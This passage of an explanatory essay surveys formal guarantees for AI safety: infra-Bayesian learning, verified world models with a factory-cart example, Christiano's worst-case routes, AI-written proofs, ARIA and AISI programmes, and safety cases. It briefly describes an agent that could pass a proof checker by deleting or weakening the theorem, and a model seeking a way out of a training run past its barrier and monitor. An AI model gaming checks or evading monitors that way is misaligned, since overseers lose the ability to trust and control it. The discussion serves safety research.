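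*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies partial hypotheses to prediction alone. The learner may give several labels, and a prediction is correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the bit sequence, "0 or 1" is correct for an odd bit but wrong for an even one, so the learner cannot avoid mistakes by always giving every label. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible limit on mistakes over N predictions is either constant, proportional to √N, or N, depending on the hypothesis class. For a million predictions, the second limit is on the order of a thousand mistakes, and the third is too weak to be useful.

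### What a computer can calculate

Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds do not account for the computation required, and their reinforcement-learning algorithm is not efficient. The market needs a bettor for every hypothesis, which is impossible for a class as large as all the settings of a big neural network.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case. The possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the action with the average outcome. A simple version of the algorithm works as follows:

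1. Keep a region of combinations of action and average outcome that the data so far support.
2. Choose the action with the best worst-case reward inside the region, and repeat it for a block of rounds.
3. If the average outcome of the block lies inside the region, the agent earned at least about V* per round. If it lies outside, enlarge the region to include it.

Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few, and nearly all blocks earn about V*. This version has regret on the order of T^(2/3). A refined version, which ends a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong, reduces this to √T, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement.

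Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes) or letting the actions form a general shape with flat sides. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The efficient case is therefore narrow, and nobody has shown that it includes hypotheses rich enough to describe a household or a road.

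### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems without changing states. When each hypothesis was a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In the first comparison, one arm of a slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism can change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the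 second, so the comparison is weak evidence for the infra-Bayesian method.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent won't take a second box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

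The most informative test had two arms that gave rewards 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table always picked the arm with the higher expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
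|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the damage from a badly wrong prior, but an agent with a correct prior does equally well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up about 0.4 points on nearly every pull by being cautious. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time, and that they have not yet extended the method to large hypothesis classes or continuous states.

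### Kosoy's case for the theory, and objections

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents this work as part of a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Like MIRI's 2014 agenda, it starts from the premise that tests are not enough without a theory. A proof would reduce the question of whether an AI system is aligned to whether the proof's assumptions hold. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol still fails if someone uses a birthday as a password. Even without calculations, a theory would give designers better concepts, as thermodynamics did for engine builders.

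Infra-Bayesianism is motivated by the claim that realizability must fail, because an agent that reasons about itself, or about another agent that is reasoning about it, cannot contain a perfect model of what it reasons about. A commenter on Gelb's article questioned whether a learner must be able to simulate the truth. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and lines and returns the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are generally infeasible to calculate for large networks. But the learner can identify the function by asking about a network where all n points are connected, since the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second.

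Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class that people can specify and a computer can learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That is convincing, but it does not follow that every class without the true environment leads to disaster. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, Gelb's learner settles on a probability of one half, which is the best its hypotheses allow and a reasonable approximation. How much a guarantee weakens depends on how the hypotheses are wrong, and designers rarely know that in advance.

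The worst-case rule can make the agent too cautious when the sets are wide. Suppose the first arm in Aryal and colleagues' comparison always yields a reward of 0.7 and the second always yields 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing the second. It earns 0.3 less per round than it could, but its regret is zero by Appel and Kosoy's definition because the hypothesis guaranteed only 0.4. A narrower hypothesis in the class, such as "the first arm yields at least 0.6", would let it learn to do better. Designers therefore need a class with many precise hypotheses, which requires more computation. With only vague hypotheses, such as one that allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car might never drive at all.

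Like HRAD's results, these theorems apply to a trained neural network only if someone proves that it behaves like one of the idealised algorithms. Kosoy considers it plausible that networks such as transformers already learn efficiently over a rich class of simple hypotheses. If so, a theory of deep learning could provide that proof. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives that research lower priority because many academics already work on it and breakthroughs could make AI systems more capable. Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" in 2023 that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time.

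## From a theorem to the deployed system

The theorems so far describe mathematical objects, such as a network with fixed weights or a learner whose hypotheses include the truth. A deployed system also has sensors, motors and users, and people want guarantees about what happens in the world when it acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee would need. They define a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

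- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The verifiers described earlier had no world model, so they could only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, they proved which advice the network gives when an intruder is far away. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also need a model of how the aircraft move and respond to the advice. If they are unsure which model is right, they can use a limit like the one Bengio and colleagues derived, which is based on the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

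### A cart that must not hit anyone

Suppose a driverless cart runs along a straight track in a factory where people sometimes walk. A small neural network receives the cart's speed and the measured distance to the nearest person. Ten times a second, it either lets the cart drive at up to some speed v for the next tenth of a second or applies the brakes fully. The specification is that the cart never touches a person while it is moving. The world model consists of four assumptions:

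- full braking slows the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second;
- people on the track move at no more than 2 metres per second;
- the distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.2 metres;
- commands take effect immediately.

The model allows people to move in any way within the speed limit, rather than predicting where they will go. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way when it is too complex to model accurately.

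From speed v, the cart stops within v/2 seconds and travels at most v²/4 metres. A person walking towards it covers at most v metres in that time, so the cart can stop before contact if the true gap is at least v²/4 + v. The gap can shrink by 0.1v + 0.2 metres before the next decision, and the sensor may overstate it by 0.2 metres. The cart can therefore safely drive at up to v for another tenth of a second if

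measured distance ≥ v²/4 + 1.1v + 0.4

At 2 metres per second, this is 3.6 metres. If the network brakes whenever the condition fails, each decision leaves enough room to stop at the next one, so by induction the cart never hits anyone while moving. The verifier only has to prove that the network brakes in every such case, across all pairs of inputs. Current tools can verify the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, so verifying a small network with two should be feasible.

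The resulting guarantee has a δ of zero unless the proof or the verifier contains an error. It holds even if a person tries to get hit, as long as they move no faster than 2 metres per second.

### When the world model is wrong

Now suppose that oil on the floor halves the braking force. From 2 metres per second, the cart needs two seconds and 2 metres to stop, and a person can come 4 metres closer in that time. The cart therefore needs a gap of 6 metres, but the proof guarantees only 3. If braking starts at a gap of 3 metres, the cart hits an approaching person about 0.8 seconds later, still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. The accident happens because the first assumption of the world model no longer holds, even though the network's inputs remain within the verified range and its outputs are as proved.

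Distribution shift therefore reappears as an error in the world model, and an adversary can cause such errors deliberately. For example, the proof does not cover someone cycling towards the cart at 5 metres per second, or sticking a film over the sensor that makes it overstate distances by 2 metres. The world model includes the threat model, because it specifies what an adversary can do.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The cart makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for a shift is

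(1 − 0.000001)^288,000 ≈ 75%

The proof doesn't give a value for ε. Suppose the factory wants to use its operating record to show that the annual probability of a modelling error is below 0.1%. By the 3/n rule from the first section, it would need about 3,000 error-free years of cart operation to establish this with 95% confidence, all under the conditions that will apply in future. Engineers know a lot about brakes and floors from other sources, so they need less operating data for a cart. For a system that encounters many kinds of situation, they may have little evidence besides the operating record.

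A *run-time monitor* can check the assumptions during use. The cart could compare how fast it slows down with the 2 metres per second that the model assumes, and switch to a slower backup controller if the brakes are weaker. But the monitor would detect the oil only when the cart braked, which might be too late for the person in front of it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the backup itself must be trustworthy, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe.

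They also argue that designers should assume distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. Even test environments can differ from what their designers assume. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so a guarantee that relied on isolation would have failed.

### Biology, society and missing measurements

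Critics of formal verification as an approach to AI safety doubt that anyone can write adequate world models for the risks that matter most. They point out that verifying the design of computer hardware that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars did not prove the landing would succeed. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash either, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money.

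One disputed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that verifies, for each requested sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. The critics reply that biology has no complete set of rules for calculating that risk. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. By comparison, a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

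A simulation also needs accurate starting data. In 2024, Google researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Society may be even harder to model, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it, and a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context. The critics also ask how buyers could know that the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

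Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to the objection that the world is too complex:

1. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes weaker accordingly.
2. An AI system can only pose a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.
3. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

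The first reply is correct, but a model that reflects our uncertainty about a new virus might put the probability of harm anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. The second shows at most that an accurate model could exist in the weights of an AI system, where people may be unable to check it. Carrying out one plan also takes less knowledge than ruling out every accident. The third is the strongest, because people can challenge or monitor an explicit assumption, as with the cart's brakes.

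Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has also argued that engineers should design new systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. Similarly, the 2024 paper lists some simpler goals, including a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the human body. Such a machine would be useful, but it could still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

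### Christiano's three routes

A separate problem is that a system can meet its specification and still be useless or dangerous. A cart that never moves meets the specification above, and so does a cart that brakes so sharply that its load falls on someone. Engineers can add clauses to rule out such cases because a cart can cause only a few kinds of accident. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't remove the ambiguity, because several sets of preferences can fit the same choices even with unlimited data.

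Paul Christiano, who had criticised MIRI's approach, considered three ways to get good worst-case performance from a trained model. He concentrated on *malign* failures, in which the system uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and left aside ordinary incompetence. He also assumed an overseer who is more capable than the system and can recognise a malign output on seeing it.

*Adversarial training* can miss failures that later appear in use, because use may test the system more thoroughly than its developers did. In Christiano's illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so a year of searching reaches about the 25th. If use amounts to a thousand times as much searching, it will reveal about ten more failures, any of which could be catastrophic.

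*Verification* would cover every input, but it needs a specification. Christiano suggested using a slow, reliable model of the overseer as the specification. Developers could then try to prove that the fast system never gives an output that the slow model would reject. The slow model would not have to run in everyday use, so it could use far more computation.

*Transparency* means examining a model's internal workings to find out how it might fail. Christiano reasoned that training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that training exercises. Since a malign failure requires intelligence, the parts responsible should already be active on the training data, where developers could look for them. However, if developers keep correcting the failures they can understand, the failures that remain may be ones they are unable to understand. Christiano therefore advised developers who find even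 one potential catastrophe to treat it as a near miss and a reason to rework the project.

The main objection is that nobody can write a good specification of what people want. Most verification methods also assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, but consulting a human overseer is slow and expensive. Christiano admitted that the specification problem at first looked unfixable, but he thought it might be solvable.

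A learned overseer reduces the problem but does not remove it. The verifier would apply the slow model to every input in a region, including many unlike its training data, and any mistakes the slow model made on those inputs would carry over to the fast system through the proof. Redwood's injury classifier was a learned specification of this kind, and contractors could still find failures in it after adversarial training. One critic also argued that transparency improves safety but does not guarantee it, because nobody can show that it reveals every way a system can fail.

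### AI-written proofs

AI has made more progress on the third component, the verifier. For ordinary software, experts write proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program whose small core, the kernel, checks every step. A single difficult lemma (a step in a larger proof) can take an expert days.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave such work to Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary programming agent. They removed the existing proofs of the 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each lemma, with the kernel's error messages as feedback, and proved them all without expert help. It also proved all 318 theorems in another collection, of which earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight.

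The original proofs are public, so the model may have learned some of them in training. Kan and colleagues therefore added 72 lemmas that had no proof in Lean, a different proof assistant, and the agent proved them in under two hours. Related proofs existed in the original library, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would do on entirely new material.

Other reports describe large time savings. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a 7,800-line proof for a compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 produced in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. But *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) still identified human effort as the main limit on large industrial projects, such as verifying the operating-system kernel seL4.

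A kernel checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people need. Kan and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to edit the file can pass this check by deleting or weakening the theorem. They added a separate check that every original statement remained. People had written those statements, and the researchers suggest generating specifications automatically as a next step.

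In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) had AI agents write the specifications as well. For three existing programs, the agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. These results are useful even if the specifications are incomplete, but the number of theorems guarantees little about safety until someone has checked that the theorems cover the dangerous behaviour.

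A proof about software also relies on a world model, which includes the software and hardware the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library. Automated tests with unusual inputs found a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The bug was in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs in order to run but which the proof did not cover.

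These proofs concern programs that people or AI systems wrote as explicit instructions. A trained network has no such structure for a proof to follow, and exact verification of networks is NP-complete. Better provers may find shorter proofs for some networks, but they can't prove a property that is false or that nobody can state.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build all three components through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which grew out of Dalrymple's ideas. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with a *gatekeeper* checking that each output met mathematical safety requirements. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

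The plan included £18 million for a non-profit to develop specialised machine-learning systems, but ARIA cancelled this part in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models, specifications and proofs. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in 2027.

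Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program's environment is much easier to describe than a hospital or an economy. There is also some evidence that the method works. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models. A separate red team will attack each verified system, which should help expose false assumptions that a proof checker can't detect.

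The programme has not given up on physical systems. Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour has a certificate. One kind of certificate is a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state. For the cart, it could be

B = (true gap) − v²/4 − v

If B is not negative at the start, and no step the world model allows can make it negative, the cart always has room to stop. For a power grid, finding such a function by hand may be hopeless, so an AI system would search for one, perhaps a function represented by a neural network. Checking a proposed function is much easier than finding it, so nobody would have to trust the system that found it.

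Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proof work. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to inspect these, for example by having AI produce surprising cases that a specification permits. This addresses the right problem, but people still have to recognise which cases are bad. The thesis also leaves open how much AI can help if its own alignment and reliability are in doubt.

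### Learning theory at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports a different approach, which starts from the training process. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for AISI's Alignment Project funding programme, treats distribution shift and worst-case inputs as ways learning can fail. Training data alone cannot determine how a system behaves on other inputs, so researchers would like to predict a learner's inductive biases from the network's design and training procedure, and then control them.

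Some problems on the list concern the gap between the average case and the worst case. Developers can reduce distribution shift by continuing to train a system on situations that arise in use, but the known guarantees for this limit only its average regret. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge assess an answer. Under certain assumptions, some forms of debate guarantee a desired property, such as honesty, in all but a share ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, 1,000 cases in a million remain unprotected. AISI asks for ways to keep ε that low after deployment and to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

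These guarantees also describe an equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing its own strategy. If training stops before reaching one, the theorem may not apply to the trained system. AISI therefore wants methods for detecting how close training has come to equilibrium.

Another question is whether theorists can bound the severity of a failure as well as its frequency. In AISI's medical example, the same adversary might cause a typing error in a discharge note or a recommendation of a hundredfold overdose. Each counts as one failure in an error rate. A hospital would find it more useful to have a bound on the worst harm an adversary of a given power could cause.

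The agenda also covers Kosoy's work. It calls for a class of hypotheses rich enough for realistic agents, but simple enough for a computer to plan and calculate regret in polynomial time. Without one, theorems about ideal learners can't be applied to agents on real hardware. AISI's interest in these research questions is not evidence that they have useful answers.

### Estimates of rare failures

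When developers can't prove that a failure is impossible, they may still be able to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, is studying how to do this from a model's internals when the failure is too rare to appear in random tests.

The linear image classifier from the section on adversarial inputs shows how this could work. Suppose an image has a score of 0.1, just above the threshold of zero for "cat", and a separate coin toss decides whether each of its 3,072 inputs rises or falls by 8/255. Given the weights, the change in the score is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.017, as before. The label changes only if the score falls by about 5.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 4 in a billion. Establishing a limit that low by random testing would take about 750 million tests without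 a change of label, while the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

A deep network is much harder to analyse, because each layer distorts the distribution of values it passes on. An estimator can approximate each layer's values with a simple distribution and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that causes a failure. But the approximation may fit common values well and extreme ones badly, and rare failures depend on the extreme values. The resulting estimate has no proven limit on its error.

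The estimate also applies only to the stated input distribution, so it gives no assurance after a distribution shift or against an adversary. It would help most with accidental failures in a setting whose inputs developers can describe well. Developers could also use it to find which of two models fails less often when neither fails in any test.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine proofs, tests, estimates and expert judgement, so developers can write one even where no theorem covers the whole system. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue.

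Dalrymple and colleagues argue that high confidence requires a safety case with quantitative guarantees. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, though engineers did not have to prove that every bridge would stand.

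The argument in a safety case is often a tree. The top claim might be "this training run will not let the model attack outside computers". The claims supporting it might be that the network connection is closed, that a monitor detects attempts to open it, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can reject the whole case by showing that one essential claim is false.

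The numbers in such a tree, like those for the layered filters discussed earlier, depend heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose the barrier and the monitor each fail in 1% of attempts, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a mistake in a common configuration file. Both then fail in about 0.11% of attempts, about eleven times as often as if the failures were independent. A capable model that looks for a way out may make joint failures even more common.

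Test evidence has similar limits. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing its safety driver to intervene. Other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars, and the old record would then be a weaker guide to future accidents. A safety case can state the assumption that other drivers will behave as they did during the test, and name someone to watch for changes. Regulators can then withdraw approval if behaviour changes, provided that the first sign of the change is not a catastrophe.
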